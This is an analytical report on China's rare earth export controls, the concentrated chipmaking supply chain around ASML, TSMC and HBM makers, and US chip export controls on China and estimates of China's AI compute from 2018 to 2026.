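On 29 September 2025 the United States extended its export restrictions to the foreign affiliates of companies it had already listed. Ten days later China announced controls on five more rare earths, on refining technology and, for the first time on this scale, on goods made abroad. A foreign product would need Chinese approval if Chinese rare earths made up 0.1% or more of its value and it had a possible military use, or if it was an advanced chip. In an example from *Tough Rocks*, an essay in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, China could have forbidden a German factory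 from selling a drone built entirely from European parts except for the Chinese rare earths in its motors and computer.

The IEA estimates that full enforcement would have put $6.5 trillion a year of production outside China at risk. This is an upper limit on losses, because it counts the value of the goods that depend on the metals. According to Rhodium, China lacked the trained staff abroad to check where foreign products ended up, and nobody knows how many foreign firms would have obeyed.

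The rule was never tested. Trump and Xi Jinping met in South Korea at the end of October 2025 and agreed to suspend their latest measures for a year. China paused the October rare earth rules and its ban on gallium, germanium and antimony, and the United States paused its affiliate rule. The April licences stayed in force. On 9 November 2026 China extended the rare earth pause to 10 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*, 2026). On 24 November it extended the other pause to 27 January 2027 (The Straits Times, *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce*, 2026), although it had just threatened countermeasures against new American chip rules.

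The truce did not cover Japan. After Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi made remarks about Taiwan, China tightened controls on dual-use exports to Japan in January 2026. In February it banned such sales to 20 Japanese firms and restricted what foreign companies could sell to them. One of the firms was TDK, a large maker of rare earth magnets.

### Did Washington back down?

The Straits Times report says the controls "helped pressure Washington to back down" in 2025, and the timing supports this. Washington negotiated soon after the car plants stopped and suspended the affiliate rule within weeks of adopting it. Analysts who want the United States to break China's hold on rare earths agree. CSIS says the controls have repeatedly restrained American use of tariffs, sanctions and export controls, and Camba credits the October 2025 threat with winning the pause on the affiliate rule.

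The concession was narrow, though, and mutual. China gave up its October rules and its ban on gallium sales, and both countries wanted relief from each other's tariffs. The main American chip controls stayed in place, and Washington tightened them again days before the next summit. As in 2010, China quickly won a limited concession but not the larger thing it wanted.

Camba thinks this leverage runs out with use, because each cut-off persuades governments to pay for alternatives. Washington has committed more than $7.3 billion to rare earths, according to CSIS. The Defense Department bought a $400 million stake in MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine, and guaranteed it at least $110 a kilogram for its main magnet metals for ten years. Rare earth refining became slightly less concentrated between 2023 and 2025, while the average share of the largest refining country across other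 key minerals rose from 70% to 72%.

Most of the money committed since April 2025 has not yet led to production. The best example of new supply is Lynas, which refines Australian ore in Malaysia and in May 2025 became the first company outside China to make commercial quantities of dysprosium oxide. The new controls had begun only a month earlier, too late to have contributed. The plant grew out of Japan's investment after 2010, so China's earlier pressure helped create a rival, but this took about fourteen years.

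Camba's claim that a ban would also hurt China's own manufacturers by driving up prices at home is harder to accept. He cites a rise of about 40% in the Chinese price of neodymium-praseodymium oxide in August 2025. But for dysprosium and terbium, which the April licences cover, the IEA found European prices about five times higher than Chinese ones. Those controls seem to have left Chinese magnet makers with a cost advantage over foreign rivals. Price guarantees could widen the gap, since American and European manufacturers would pay more for metal while competing with Chinese cars and magnets in other markets. Rhodium warns that importers might then buy finished goods from China instead.

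### How long replacement takes

In 2010 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for the US Congress, warned that rebuilding an American rare earth supply chain might take up to 15 years. Gizmodo quoted the warning in a 2014 article that called China's rare earth weapon a dud. In 2025, 15 years after the warning, American mines supplied about a third of the country's consumption and China still supplied most of the imports. Later estimates of the time needed depend on how much of the supply has to be replaced.

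| Estimate | What has to be replaced | When |
|---|---|---|
| GAO, 2010 | the American supply chain | up to 15 years |
| Camba, January 2026 | enough to blunt China's advantage | early 2030s, if planned projects open on time |
| CSIS, 2026 | a considerable part of American defence needs | by about 2030; unclear for civilian industry |
| IEA, 2026 | all demand outside China | not by 2035 on present plans |

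According to the IEA, existing operations and their planned expansions would cover about half of the mining that countries outside China need by 2035, a quarter of the refining and well under a fifth of the magnets. Announced projects would narrow these gaps but not close them. Closing them would take about $60 billion over a decade, a modest sum for a group of rich countries. But private investors have to worry that China will let prices fall again, as they did after 2011. The war in the Gulf has added to the costs by disrupting sulphur supplies, and in May 2026 China curbed exports of sulphuric acid, which refiners use to process rare earths.

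Importers could protect themselves much sooner by stockpiling than by building refineries. The IEA estimates that holding a year's worth of magnet rare earth imports for all countries outside China would have a net cost of about $200 million. Tripling the price of rare earths would add only 0.1% to the cost of a car, so carmakers could easily bear higher prices. Some carmakers stopped work in 2025 because they had no magnets, and a year's stock would have kept them running through every interruption since 2010.

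ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, expected in January 2026 that China would use its leverage again before new supplies eroded it. Japan reasoned similarly in 1941 when it went to war before its oil ran out, although it was the target of an embargo rather than the state imposing one. A large stockpile in importing countries would weaken China's position within months, so China probably has the most to gain from another cut-off before they have built one.

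## How chipmaking came to depend on a few firms, 1980s to 2026

China controls rare earths largely because other countries gave up work they once did when buying was cheaper. The United States and its allies have similar control over advanced chips, partly for the same reason. But only one company makes the machine that prints the finest patterns, because every rival that tried to build one gave up. Most of the firms that control the critical steps in chipmaking are in countries with few raw materials of their own.

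### From design to package

Nvidia, the American company that sells the most AI processors, designs them and pays other firms to make them. Its engineers describe what the chip should do, and design software turns the description into a layout of billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The layout has to follow the rules of the factory that will make the chip. ABI Research notes that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's processors, certifies its design methods with the three leading software firms. A designer who changes software or factory therefore has to redo much of the work.

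A chip factory, or fab, coats a wafer of very pure silicon with photoresist, a chemical that reacts to light. A lithography machine then projects the pattern for one layer onto the wafer from a plate called a mask. The most advanced machines use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and older ones use deep ultraviolet (DUV). Other machines wash away part of the photoresist, etch the material underneath with reactive gases and deposit a new film, sometimes only a few atoms thick. The fab repeats this cycle for every layer. According to The Economist's *Race on to build complex machines producing AI chips*, a leading processor can have more than 70 layers and over 100 kilometres of wiring on a piece of silicon little bigger than a postage stamp.

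The processor also needs memory that can feed it data fast enough. Memory makers build this high-bandwidth memory (HBM) by stacking ordinary memory chips, known as DRAM, and connecting them with wires that run vertically through the silicon. In the last step, packaging, TSMC mounts the processor and several memory stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

| Step | Leading firms | Share of world sales |
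|---|---|---|
| Design software | Synopsys, Cadence (US); Siemens EDA (US, German-owned) | 32%, 29% and 13% (2024) |
| AI processor design | Nvidia (US) | largest seller |
| EUV lithography | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% |
| All lithography | ASML; Nikon and Canon (Japan) | about 90%; about 10% together |
| Etching and deposition | Applied Materials, Lam Research (US); Tokyo Electron (Japan) | with ASML and KLA (US), 70–75% of all fab tools |
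| Coating and developing photoresist | Tokyo Electron (Japan) | 91% |
| Making chips for other firms | TSMC (Taiwan); Samsung (South Korea); SMIC (China) | 75%, 6.4% and about 5% (third quarter of 2026) |
| HBM | SK hynix, Samsung (South Korea); Micron (US) | 50%, 33% and 18% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Packaging of AI processors | TSMC (Taiwan) | main supplier |

The fab shares come from the market researcher Counterpoint, as reported by Lahiri (2026) in *What Is Going on With Taiwan Semiconductor Stock on Friday?* They cover both old and new kinds of chip, so they understate TSMC's lead in AI processors, which SMIC's smaller Taiwanese and American rivals do not make. The HBM shares are also Counterpoint's and appear in a Korean news report, 박 (2026), *삼성전자, 2Q HBM 점유율 21%→33% '껑충'*. The table's design software figures come from TrendForce's *Five-Year-Old Chinese EDA Firm Univista Sets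 Sights on IPO* (2025). Kundojjala, Patel and Wong (2026), in *EDA Market Primer*, put the same three firms at over 85%, including the share of a company that Synopsys has since bought. The figures for fab tools and photoresist equipment are the least reliable because they come from an unsigned online guide, The Machine Behind AI's *Semiconductor Equipment*.

### How small a machine can print

Three things determine how fine a pattern a lithography machine can print in one exposure:

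R = k₁ × λ / NA

R is half the distance from one line to the next in a dense pattern. λ is the wavelength of the light. NA, the numerical aperture, measures how wide a cone of light the lens or mirror can focus. The factor k₁ covers everything else that engineers can improve, such as the mask, the angle of the light and the photoresist, and physics does not allow it to fall below 0.25 for a single exposure. The best DUV machines and the standard EUV machines give:

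- DUV: 0.28 × 193 nm / 1.35 ≈ 40 nm
- EUV: 0.32 × 13.5 nm / 0.33 ≈ 13 nm

The DUV figure depends on a layer of water between the lens and the wafer, because the numerical aperture cannot exceed 1 in air. Around 2000, chipmakers expected to move from 193 nm light to 157 nm, but the new lenses split the light and blurred the image. Hofman (2023), in *How immersion lithography saved Moore's Law*, an article published by ASML, describes how the company's engineers used purified water instead. By 2006 this had raised the aperture of its machines from 0.93 to 1.2, and later machines reached 1.35. ASML has since raised the aperture of its newest EUV machines to 0.55, which brings R down to about 8 nm.

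A fab without EUV machines can still make finer features by splitting one layer's pattern between several masks. It prints every other line, etches them, coats the wafer again and prints the remaining lines in the gaps. Two rounds can turn a 40 nm pattern into a 20 nm one, and four can reach about 10 nm. But each round has to line up almost perfectly with the last and needs its own etching, and often its own deposition.

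ASML estimates that a "7 nm" chip (the name is a marketing label, no longer a measurement) takes nine lithography steps with EUV and 34 with DUV. A DUV machine that handles 6,000 wafers a day in single passes could take only about 176 a day through all 34 steps. More steps also mean more defects. If each step spoiled 1% of chips, a rate chosen only for illustration, 91% would still work after nine steps and 71% after 34. Withholding EUV machines therefore makes advanced chips scarcer and more expensive for the target, but does not by itself prevent the target from making them.

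### Why only ASML makes EUV machines

In the early 1980s two Japanese companies, Nikon and Canon, led the lithography industry. ASML began in 1984 as a joint venture of the Dutch electronics company Philips, and it came close to bankruptcy several times before the mid-1990s, according to MIT Technology Review's *How ASML took over the chipmaking chessboard*.

Few people expected EUV to work. Air and glass absorb EUV light, so the machine has to operate in a vacuum and use mirrors instead of lenses. To make the light, it fires lasers at 50,000 droplets of molten tin every second. VerWey (2024) recounts in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that when the Japanese engineer Hiroo Kinoshita presented early images in 1986, his audience seemed unwilling to believe them. In 1997 an American industry task force ranked EUV fourth among the possible successors to DUV.

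By then the American government had stopped funding its EUV programme. Intel, which needed finer chips, formed a consortium that paid three national laboratories $250 million to continue the work. The government did not want to help Japanese toolmakers, so it kept Nikon and Canon out. It let ASML join in 1999 after the company promised to build a factory in the United States, to buy 55% of the parts for its EUV machines from American suppliers and to share its own research. In 2001 ASML bought Silicon Valley Group, which had the last American-owned lithography business.

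The former head of the consortium later wrote that excluding the Japanese firms had prevented "a robust competitive environment" for EUV. The exclusion was probably only part of the reason competition didn't develop. Nikon kept working on EUV for another decade, with help from Intel, which bought $90 million of its bonds in 2003 partly to keep it competing. But Nikon had also spent heavily on printing with electron beams, which never became fast enough, and Canon had lost years on X-rays. Canon gave up on EUV in 2009 and Nikon in 2011.

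By then most companies could not afford EUV machines. Suppliers had quoted $15–20 million for one in 2001, but the first that ASML delivered to a customer, in 2010, cost $120 million. ASML was short of cash, and in 2012 it sold shares to its three biggest customers. Intel committed $4 billion to the scheme, and Samsung and TSMC committed $1 billion each. ASML spent $6.5 billion on research over 17 years before sales rose sharply in 2017, and the first products with EUV-made chips appeared in 2019.

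Canon is now trying a different method, pressing the pattern into a liquid resin like a stamp. It says this costs about 40% less than a comparable ASML machine. But its latest model handles 110 wafers an hour, against more than 180 for ASML's newest, and a speck of dirt on the stamp repeats a flaw across the wafer. The method may suit memory chips, which tolerate more defects than processors.

### The suppliers' suppliers

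ASML reportedly makes only about 15% of an EUV machine. Some 5,000 suppliers provide the rest, and several of them would be very hard to replace. Two are German: Zeiss makes all the mirrors, whose flaws are measured in trillionths of a metre, and TRUMPF makes the powerful lasers that vaporise the tin. ASML offered $2.5 billion in 2012 for Cymer, the San Diego firm that developed the light source, and bought it soon afterwards. Two Japanese companies, AGC and Hoya, supply the blank plates for EUV masks, and Japanese firms also make most of the photoresists.

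A government that cannot persuade the Netherlands might therefore work through Germany or Japan, or withhold parts made in its own country. A state trying to build its own EUV machine would have to replace Zeiss and the other suppliers as well as copy ASML's design. The Economist quotes an analyst who thinks this supplier network would be as much of an obstacle as EUV light.

Chipmakers still depend on toolmakers after buying a machine. Fabs run day and night, parts wear out, and tin from the light source fouls the nearby mirrors. Toolmakers supply engineers and spare parts throughout a machine's life, and Yole Group's *Status of the Wafer Fab Equipment Industry 2026* (2026) reports that their service income keeps growing as more machines go into use. A ban on servicing can therefore reduce the output of machines that the target already owns, which a ban on sales cannot do. This gives governments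 some influence over the many tools that Chinese fabs have already bought. It is hard to know how quickly output would fall, because an owner can strip one machine to repair another.

### Industry without ore

The Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea mine very little of what their chip industries use. They import:

- neon, the main gas in DUV lasers, much of which Ukraine purified before the Russian invasion of 2022
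- fluorspar, the source of the fluorine in etching gases and cleaning acids
- tungsten for the tiny connections between a chip's layers
- helium for cooling wafers, much of it from Qatar
- gallium and germanium for certain kinds of chip
- rare earths for the magnets that move the wafer inside the machine

China is the largest producer of fluorspar, tungsten, gallium, germanium and rare earths. Taiwan and South Korea also import nearly all their oil and gas, much of it normally through the Strait of Hormuz. In the earlier table of what a target has at home, all four countries belong in the cell for industry but no raw material.

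Fabs use so little of most of these minerals that a year's stock would be cheap, as with rare earths. Helium is an exception because it leaks away and is expensive to store for long.

### What concentration does to a control

With so few suppliers, those enforcing a control have little to monitor. By contrast, the ports of Mozambique handled well over a hundred tankers a year during the Rhodesian embargo. An EUV machine weighs about 180 tonnes, travels in 40 containers and needs ASML's help to run, so ASML knows where each one is. Finished processors are much harder to track because each one fits in a coat pocket and many distributors sell them.

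There are also few governments to persuade, but any of them can refuse. The effect of a refusal depends on which step of chipmaking that country's firms carry out. Firms at the same step can replace one another, so a control on HBM needs both South Korea and the United States. But a chip needs every step, so closing one is enough in principle. If the Netherlands had refused to restrict lithography, the United States could still have withheld design software, because its rules cover all three main suppliers. Closing several steps makes the control stronger because the target then has to rebuild several industries.

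The Herfindahl index is a poor measure of this dependence because the score varies with how suppliers are grouped. Using the firms' shares in the table, EUV lithography scores 10,000, contract chipmaking about 5,700, HBM about 3,900 and design software about 2,000. But Washington can stop all three software firms, and counting them as one supplier raises the software score to about 5,500. Two of the three HBM makers are South Korean, so counting by country raises the HBM score to about 7,200.

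Each government's firms also stand to lose sales. ASML's revenue in 2025 was $27.5 billion, according to TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*, and chipmakers worldwide spent $129 billion on fab equipment that year. Suppliers spend part of this income on research for their next machines, so long-lasting controls can erode the technical lead that made the controls possible. The losses are also uneven, because a country with one dominant toolmaker may lose a large share of its high-tech exports to support a policy Washington designed.

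Retaliation is easier when there are few targets. In 2025 the United States restricted sales of design software to China, then lifted the restrictions on condition that China speed up approvals for mineral exports, as TrendForce reported. Synopsys, Cadence and Siemens resumed serving Chinese customers. The United States had a stronger position in software than China has in most minerals, but it gave way because China could withhold minerals that American industry needed quickly. The Netherlands, Japan and South Korea have less to bargain with, and China has already restricted mineral exports to Japan over a political quarrel.

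Production in Taiwan faces a further risk because China claims the island. Like Germany's synthetic fuel plants, TSMC's most advanced fabs are too big to hide or disperse. TSMC has promised to invest $265 billion in the United States and already makes some of Nvidia's processors in Arizona. This spreads production across two countries, but the same company still does it.

### Hard to enter, or easy to buy

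A step in chipmaking may have few suppliers because other firms cannot do the work, or because they can but find it cheaper to buy. Market shares do not distinguish between these cases. Export controls encourage firms to stop buying and do the work themselves, which has a large effect only if they are able to.

*A Model of the Chip War* (Park 2021) models an export control in a market with one advanced supplier, two customers, and two less advanced firms that could enter if a customer helped them improve. Before any control, the advanced supplier keeps these firms out by offering a better price. When its government stops it from selling to one customer, that customer pays to bring a newcomer up to standard. Having already paid to switch, the customer has little reason to return once the ban ends. In the model, the control works only if nearly every firm that could enter stays out, and the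 controlling government may have to compensate other countries for their lost profits.

Park based the model on a 2019 dispute in which Japan restricted exports of chipmaking materials to South Korea. Korean firms turned to new suppliers, and Japan's near-monopoly weakened. The model's result depends on Park's stated assumption that the newcomers are already good enough to be worth helping. In 2019, some chemical companies were close to the leaders' standard. But no company is close to ASML in EUV, and Nikon and Canon could not make it profitable despite decades of experience.

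The memory market is easier to enter. The Chinese company CXMT nearly doubled its share of the DRAM market to 7% in the year to mid-2026, according to Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026). A worldwide shortage helped by pushing up prices, and Apple reportedly lobbied the American government for permission to use CXMT's chips. HBM is harder to make than ordinary DRAM, but the lead can change quickly among firms that already know how to make it. Samsung's share of the HBM market rose from 15% to 33% in a year. Controls on HBM delay newcomers mainly until they learn to stack and connect the chips.

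Etching and deposition tools seem to lie between the two. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *China's Semiconductor Equipment Companies Gain Share Despite U.S. Sanctions* (2026), Chinese toolmakers' share of world sales of fab equipment rose from 1.2% in 2021 to 6.5% in 2025. The size of these shares is doubtful, since the article puts the whole market at $41.4 billion, about a third of Yole Group's figure. But even a rough fivefold rise suggests that Chinese fabs had bought foreign tools partly out of convenience.

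The three leading design software firms have kept almost the same market share, with 75% in 2021, according to TelecomLead's *US EDA software ban may impact China's IC design*, and 74% in 2024. Writing a rival program is much cheaper than building an EUV machine, but engineers have put years of work into the tools they know, and fabs test their processes with those tools. Customers have little reason to switch while their current supplier is still available. A ban removes that option, so the steady market share is weak evidence of how long the American firms' advantage would last under one.

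TSMC gained its position partly because many chip companies stopped building advanced fabs, since hiring TSMC was cheaper, and partly because Samsung, which stayed in the business and spent heavily on it, fell behind. Samsung's share slipped to 6.4% in the third quarter of 2026 as it struggled to raise the proportion of working chips from its newest process.

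## Controls on chips and chipmaking tools for China, 2018 to 2026

China already had a large chip industry when the United States began to restrict what it could buy. SMIC, China's biggest contract chipmaker, ran its fabs on American, Dutch and Japanese machines. Huawei, which makes phones and network equipment, designed its own processors but had TSMC make the best of them in Taiwan. China made older chips but not the most advanced ones, and successive American governments have tried to keep it that way.

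### What each step denied

In April 2018 the US Commerce Department barred American firms from supplying ZTE, a Chinese maker of telecoms equipment that had broken a settlement over sanctions on Iran and North Korea. ZTE stopped most of its business within weeks and resumed in July, after President Trump accepted a fine in place of the ban. Later measures covered whole technologies as well as single companies.

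| Date | Measure | What it denied | What China could still get |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2019 | American listing of Huawei | American parts and software for Huawei | TSMC's chips for Huawei, until 2020 |
| 2019 | Dutch refusal to license EUV | the finest lithography | all DUV machines |
| October 2022 | American rules for all of China | the fastest AI processors; American tools and staff for advanced fabs | slower processors; Dutch and Japanese tools |
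| 2023 | Dutch and Japanese licences | the newest immersion machines, some other tools | older immersion machines |
| December 2024 | American memory and tool rules | HBM and more kinds of tool | HBM in stock; older immersion machines |
| April to July 2025 | H20 ban, then reversal | Nvidia's H20, for about three months | the H20 again |
| January 2026 | case-by-case licences for the H200 | nothing new, since it loosened a ban | H200s for approved buyers, up to a cap |

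The Commerce Department put Huawei on its Entity List of foreign organisations that American firms may not supply without a licence. Because TSMC is not American, it could keep making Huawei's chips until 2020, when the department extended its rules to foreign chips made with American tools. The department added SMIC to the list the same year and the memory maker YMTC in 2022, according to Tom's Hardware's *Congress moves to strip the DoC of chip-export discretion*. In 2019 Washington also pressed the Dutch government to stop ASML from selling China an EUV machine. No EUV machine has entered China since, according to AI Futures Project's *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress*.

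Chinese firms that were not on the list could still buy the restricted goods, so in October 2022 the department wrote rules for the whole country. American firms needed licences, which they would rarely get, to sell the fastest AI processors to China or to supply any Chinese factory making advanced chips. Americans needed permission to work for such factories. Nvidia slowed its processors to fit the limits. When the department tightened the limits a year later, Nvidia designed the H20, which was slower still.

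Dutch and Japanese toolmakers could still sell China some tools that American ones could not. The three governments reportedly reached an informal agreement on lithography tools in January 2023, according to *The Lithography Loophole* (Fedasiuk and Torres, 2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that favours tighter controls. Both allies introduced licence requirements that year, but the Netherlands did not cover some immersion and measuring tools until September 2024. That gave Chinese fabs almost two years after the American rules to stockpile them. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, an October 2025 report by the House Select Committee on the CCP, found that the controls barred sales of advanced DUV machines only to particular Chinese companies, so others kept buying them.

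The December 2024 rules stopped sales of HBM, which Huawei had bought from South Korea, though Chinese firms had stocked up beforehand. The rules also restricted software that would help a fab split fine patterns between several masks on older immersion machines. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the Biden administration updated its chip controls every year, but the Trump administration made no substantive update in the following year and a half.

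### The H20 and the H200

The Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China in April 2025, then allowed them again in July. Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15% of its revenue from AI chips in China. But the H20 had brought in only about $50 million when Nvidia reported its results that November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Can Nvidia Really Reboot China Sales With Its H200 Export Pivot?*. Chinese officials were steering state bodies away from Nvidia's products.

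In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell China the H200, a much stronger chip than the H20. The Decoder's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang says he checks out Nvidia memes* puts its performance at roughly double. That may be fair for running a finished model, where memory speed matters most, but the H200's raw calculating speed is six or seven times the H20's.

The rule that followed in January 2026 replaced a presumption of refusal with case-by-case review. According to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China*, Nvidia could ship China no more than half as many chips as it sold to American customers for use in the United States. The sales could not reduce supplies to American buyers, an independent American laboratory had to test the chips, and importing them for testing incurred a 25% tariff. Washington approved ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba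 and Tencent.

Few of the chips reached them, because the Chinese government restricted imports to make technology companies use domestic processors. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong this autumn for permission to enter the mainland, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. An H200 performs at least as well as an H100, so admitting them all would have added at least 600,000 H100 equivalents to a stock of Chinese-designed chips equivalent to about a million H100s. Chinese officials seem to have accepted a shortage now so that their own chipmakers would have customers.

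Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of the licensed chips in the quarter to October 2026, about 2% of its revenue, then stopped shipping them, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. China accounted for 26% of Nvidia's revenue in 2021. Nvidia gave no reason, but it was under scrutiny in Congress after a scandal that led its chief executive, Jensen Huang, to step down for 11 days. Congress is considering the AI Overwatch Act, which would write the existing ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell processors into law for at least 18 months.

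### Yields and memory

China's own production is the floor below which these controls cannot push it. SMIC made 7 nm chips without EUV in 2022. By late 2025 it was making the Kirin 9030 Pro, the most advanced chip produced in China, which performed like a three-year-old flagship Android phone chip, according to Kwang and Lee, in *Can China’s chip ambitions reshape the global tech landscape?*

Making such chips on DUV machines is wasteful. Hindustan Times' *Not all America's new chip curbs on China are well-advised* reports that industry insiders put the yield, the share of chips on a wafer that work, at about 40%, compared with the usual 80%, so a fab has to process twice as many wafers for each good chip. Fedasiuk and Torres estimate that each wafer also takes one and a half to two times as many hours on lithography machines as at TSMC, so a good Chinese chip needs three to four times the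 machine time.

SMIC is also developing a 5 nm process. Fedasiuk and Torres cite estimates that it costs 40–50% more than TSMC's and that its yield is as low as 20%. If the extra cost is per wafer and TSMC's yield is 80%, each working chip would cost nearly six times as much as TSMC's. David Dai, an analyst at the broker Bernstein, thinks Chinese chipmakers can't shrink their chips any further with the tools they have. A government that badly wants AI chips might still pay for a process that no commercial buyer would choose.

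Huawei shipped about 800,000 Ascend AI processors in 2025, mostly using dies (the individual chips cut from a wafer) that TSMC had made earlier. Huawei was expected to use up this stock, the one in the earlier illustration, in 2026. Huawei's reported target for 2026 was 1.6 million dies. Some Ascend processors use two dies, so this could mean as few as 800,000 processors, about as many as in 2025.

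Each processor also needs HBM. If Huawei had dies for 800,000 processors but HBM for only 500,000, it would ship 500,000, and a better yield at SMIC would not raise that number. China's main DRAM maker, CXMT, can use the same older immersion machines as SMIC. Nick Brown, co-founder of the Center for Technology and Statecraft, a new American think tank, told ChinaTalk that these machines are good enough for HBM2E, the generation before HBM3, and perhaps for some HBM3. Fedasiuk and Torres consider processor dies a harder problem for China than memory or packaging, but memory could limit output once the stockpile of foreign HBM is gone.

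### Why the estimates of China's compute differ

Published estimates put China at anywhere from 1% to 10% of the American level.

| Source | What it compares | China's share |
|---|---|---|
| Fedasiuk and Torres, April 2026 | current chipmaking capacity, against the American-led supply chain | 1–2% |
| ChinaTalk, October 2026 | AI chips in place, about 1 million H100 equivalents against 30 million | about 3% |
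| ChinaTalk, adding chips rented abroad | nearly 2 million against 30 million | about 6% |
| Brown, 2026 | the most that China's present machines could make up to 2035, against American output | about 10% |

These estimates are compatible because they measure different things. ChinaTalk counts chips accumulated over several years, many of them with TSMC dies, so its share is higher than the share of current production. It seems to count only Chinese-designed chips, which leaves out the Nvidia processors that Chinese firms bought legally or from smugglers. Brown's tenth is an upper limit that China would reach only if it made nothing but AI chips. The best estimate of what China can make for itself today is 1–2%.

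That figure is below Brown's ceiling because lithography does not limit China's output of AI chips today. Fedasiuk and Torres calculate that the immersion machines China bought in 2024 alone could process several million 7 nm wafers if they ran without stopping. If 60 large AI dies fit on a wafer and 40% of them work, each wafer gives 24 good dies, and Huawei's 1.6 million dies would need about 67,000 wafers, a few per cent of that capacity. Most of the machines print phone chips, memory and the ordinary chips in cars and appliances, while shortages of other advanced tools, low yields and probably memory limit what the rest can produce.

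### The machines China bought

China's share of ASML's equipment sales rose from about 15% in 2022 to 40% in 2024 while the controls were in place, according to Hindustan Times. The newspaper also cites an estimate that Chinese fabs now have at least 340 DUV machines, more than twice as many as at the end of 2023. That increase matches Brown's estimate that China imported about 90 immersion machines a year in 2024 and 2025, nearly two-thirds of all those ASML exported.

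Unlike oil, which an importer uses up, a lithography machine works for many years, so a ban on new sales leaves the buyer with the capacity it already has. The Dutch restricted EUV machines before China had any, and China still uses none in production. They restricted immersion machines late and in stages, and China built up one of the world's largest fleets.

### Chinese machines

Chinese companies have begun to make their own immersion machines, but in small numbers. According to TrendForce, Reuters reported in July 2026 that mass production had started under Shanghai Aishengna, a little-known state-owned company. The plan was to make about five machines in 2026 and 20 in 2027, while ASML shipped 131 in 2025, according to HotHardware's *China's New DUV Lithography Machines Mark A Major Shift*. The Chinese machines still need Japanese parts and are slower and less reliable than ASML's.

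In September Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* reported that no Chinese firm had established mass production of immersion machines for chips at 45 nm and below. Both accounts could be true if five machines went to fabs for testing in a year. Shipping a machine also matters much less than a fab being able to rely on it for volume production.

Chinese engineers finished a prototype EUV machine in early 2025 that fills almost a whole factory floor. According to a Reuters investigation cited by TrendForce, it generates EUV light but had not produced a working chip by late 2025. People in the project told Reuters that building it would have been nearly impossible without former ASML employees. The prototype contains parts from old ASML machines, and about 100 recent graduates work on copying components. According to Tom's Hardware, earlier claims that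 Huawei would mass-produce EUV machines in 2026 remain unconfirmed.

AI Futures Project estimated when China could replace foreign lithography machines by adding ASML's development times to Chinese starting points. It judged that China's best immersion prototype in 2025 was similar to ASML's 2007 machines. From that point, ASML took 8 years to build a machine capable of 7 nm work, and TSMC was producing 7 nm chips in volume after 11 years, which suggests 2033–2036 for China. Counting instead from when the global industry and China's each began work on DUV gives 2032–2038. The same methods give 2037–2044 for EUV.

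AI Futures Project acknowledges that one company's history is weak evidence. China knows which of ASML's choices worked, its third national chip fund has $48 billion to spend, and AI tools may speed up the engineering. But its suppliers of optics and light-sensitive chemicals are far less experienced than ASML's were. Chinese fabs have also avoided domestic lithography machines whenever they could buy ASML's, so Chinese toolmakers have had little of the testing needed to turn prototypes into products. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis expects entirely Chinese DUV machines by 2030. That seems early unless fabs start using the machines in quantity very soon.

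### Have the controls sped up Chinese toolmaking?

ASML's chief financial officer, Roger Dassen, argues that the further restrictions Congress is considering would speed up China's development of competing machines (Zhang, 2026, *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China’s Access To Chipmaking Tools*). ASML stands to lose sales, but there is evidence for his claim. Chinese suppliers' share of the chipmaking tools sold in China rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, according to Bernstein's figures in Hindustan Times.

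China wanted to make its own chipmaking tools before the controls began. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* lists targets that Chinese planners published in 2015, including making half of the country's 90 nm lithography machines at home before 2020 and producing immersion machines before 2025. China missed the first target by a wide margin, since SMEE, its main lithography company, has sold almost none of its 90 nm machines.

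From 2015, China had plans and some of the money to develop its own chipmaking tools, but its fabs preferred better foreign ones. When they could no longer count on getting foreign tools, they bought Chinese ones for etching, deposition and cleaning, and the Chinese suppliers improved. Lithography remained an exception, partly because ASML kept selling to Chinese fabs. A complete ban on immersion machines would give SMEE and Aishengna the captive customers they have lacked.

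That supports ASML's claim that a ban would speed up China's work on its own machines, but does not show by how much. A lithography machine is much harder to build than an etching tool, and SMIC already has good reason to help local toolmakers because it is cut off from new machines for its advanced fabs. If a ban brought a Chinese machine forward from 2035 to 2032, the United States would still have gained several years in which China's fleet could not grow. The ban would backfire only if China would otherwise have kept buying Dutch machines and remained dependent on them, and its plans since 2015 suggest that it did not intend to remain dependent.

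### Brown's model of China's ceiling

Brown's model asks how many AI chips China could make if lithography were the only limit. If it buys no more immersion machines, its output stays near a tenth of America's through 2035. If it goes on importing about 90 a year, as in 2024 and 2025, it could approach parity within ten years. The result rests on several assumptions:

- Chinese firms learn to make the etching and deposition tools they can't buy, so nothing except lithography holds them back.
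- Fabs move every immersion machine to advanced lines and print only AI chips, "not a single smartphone".
- Chinese companies can't make good enough immersion machines in large numbers until some time in the 2030s.
- Near-parity also requires American production to level off while China's accelerates.

The first two assumptions favour China, so the lower figure is robust. Because China also needs phones, cars and memory, it will not devote its whole fleet to AI, and with no more imports its actual output should fall well below a tenth. The third assumption favours the case for a ban, since imports would matter much less if Chinese toolmakers could supply 90 adequate machines a year by the early 2030s.

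The claim about parity is weaker. With 340 machines now and 90 more each year for nine years, China would have roughly 1,150 in 2035, or 3.4 times today's fleet. If the present fleet could reach a tenth of American output, the larger one could reach about a third, which would still be a large rise. Newer machines are somewhat faster, but slower growth in American production would have to close most of the remaining gap. Brown doesn't present parity as the likely outcome and says the relative advantage matters more than who is ahead.

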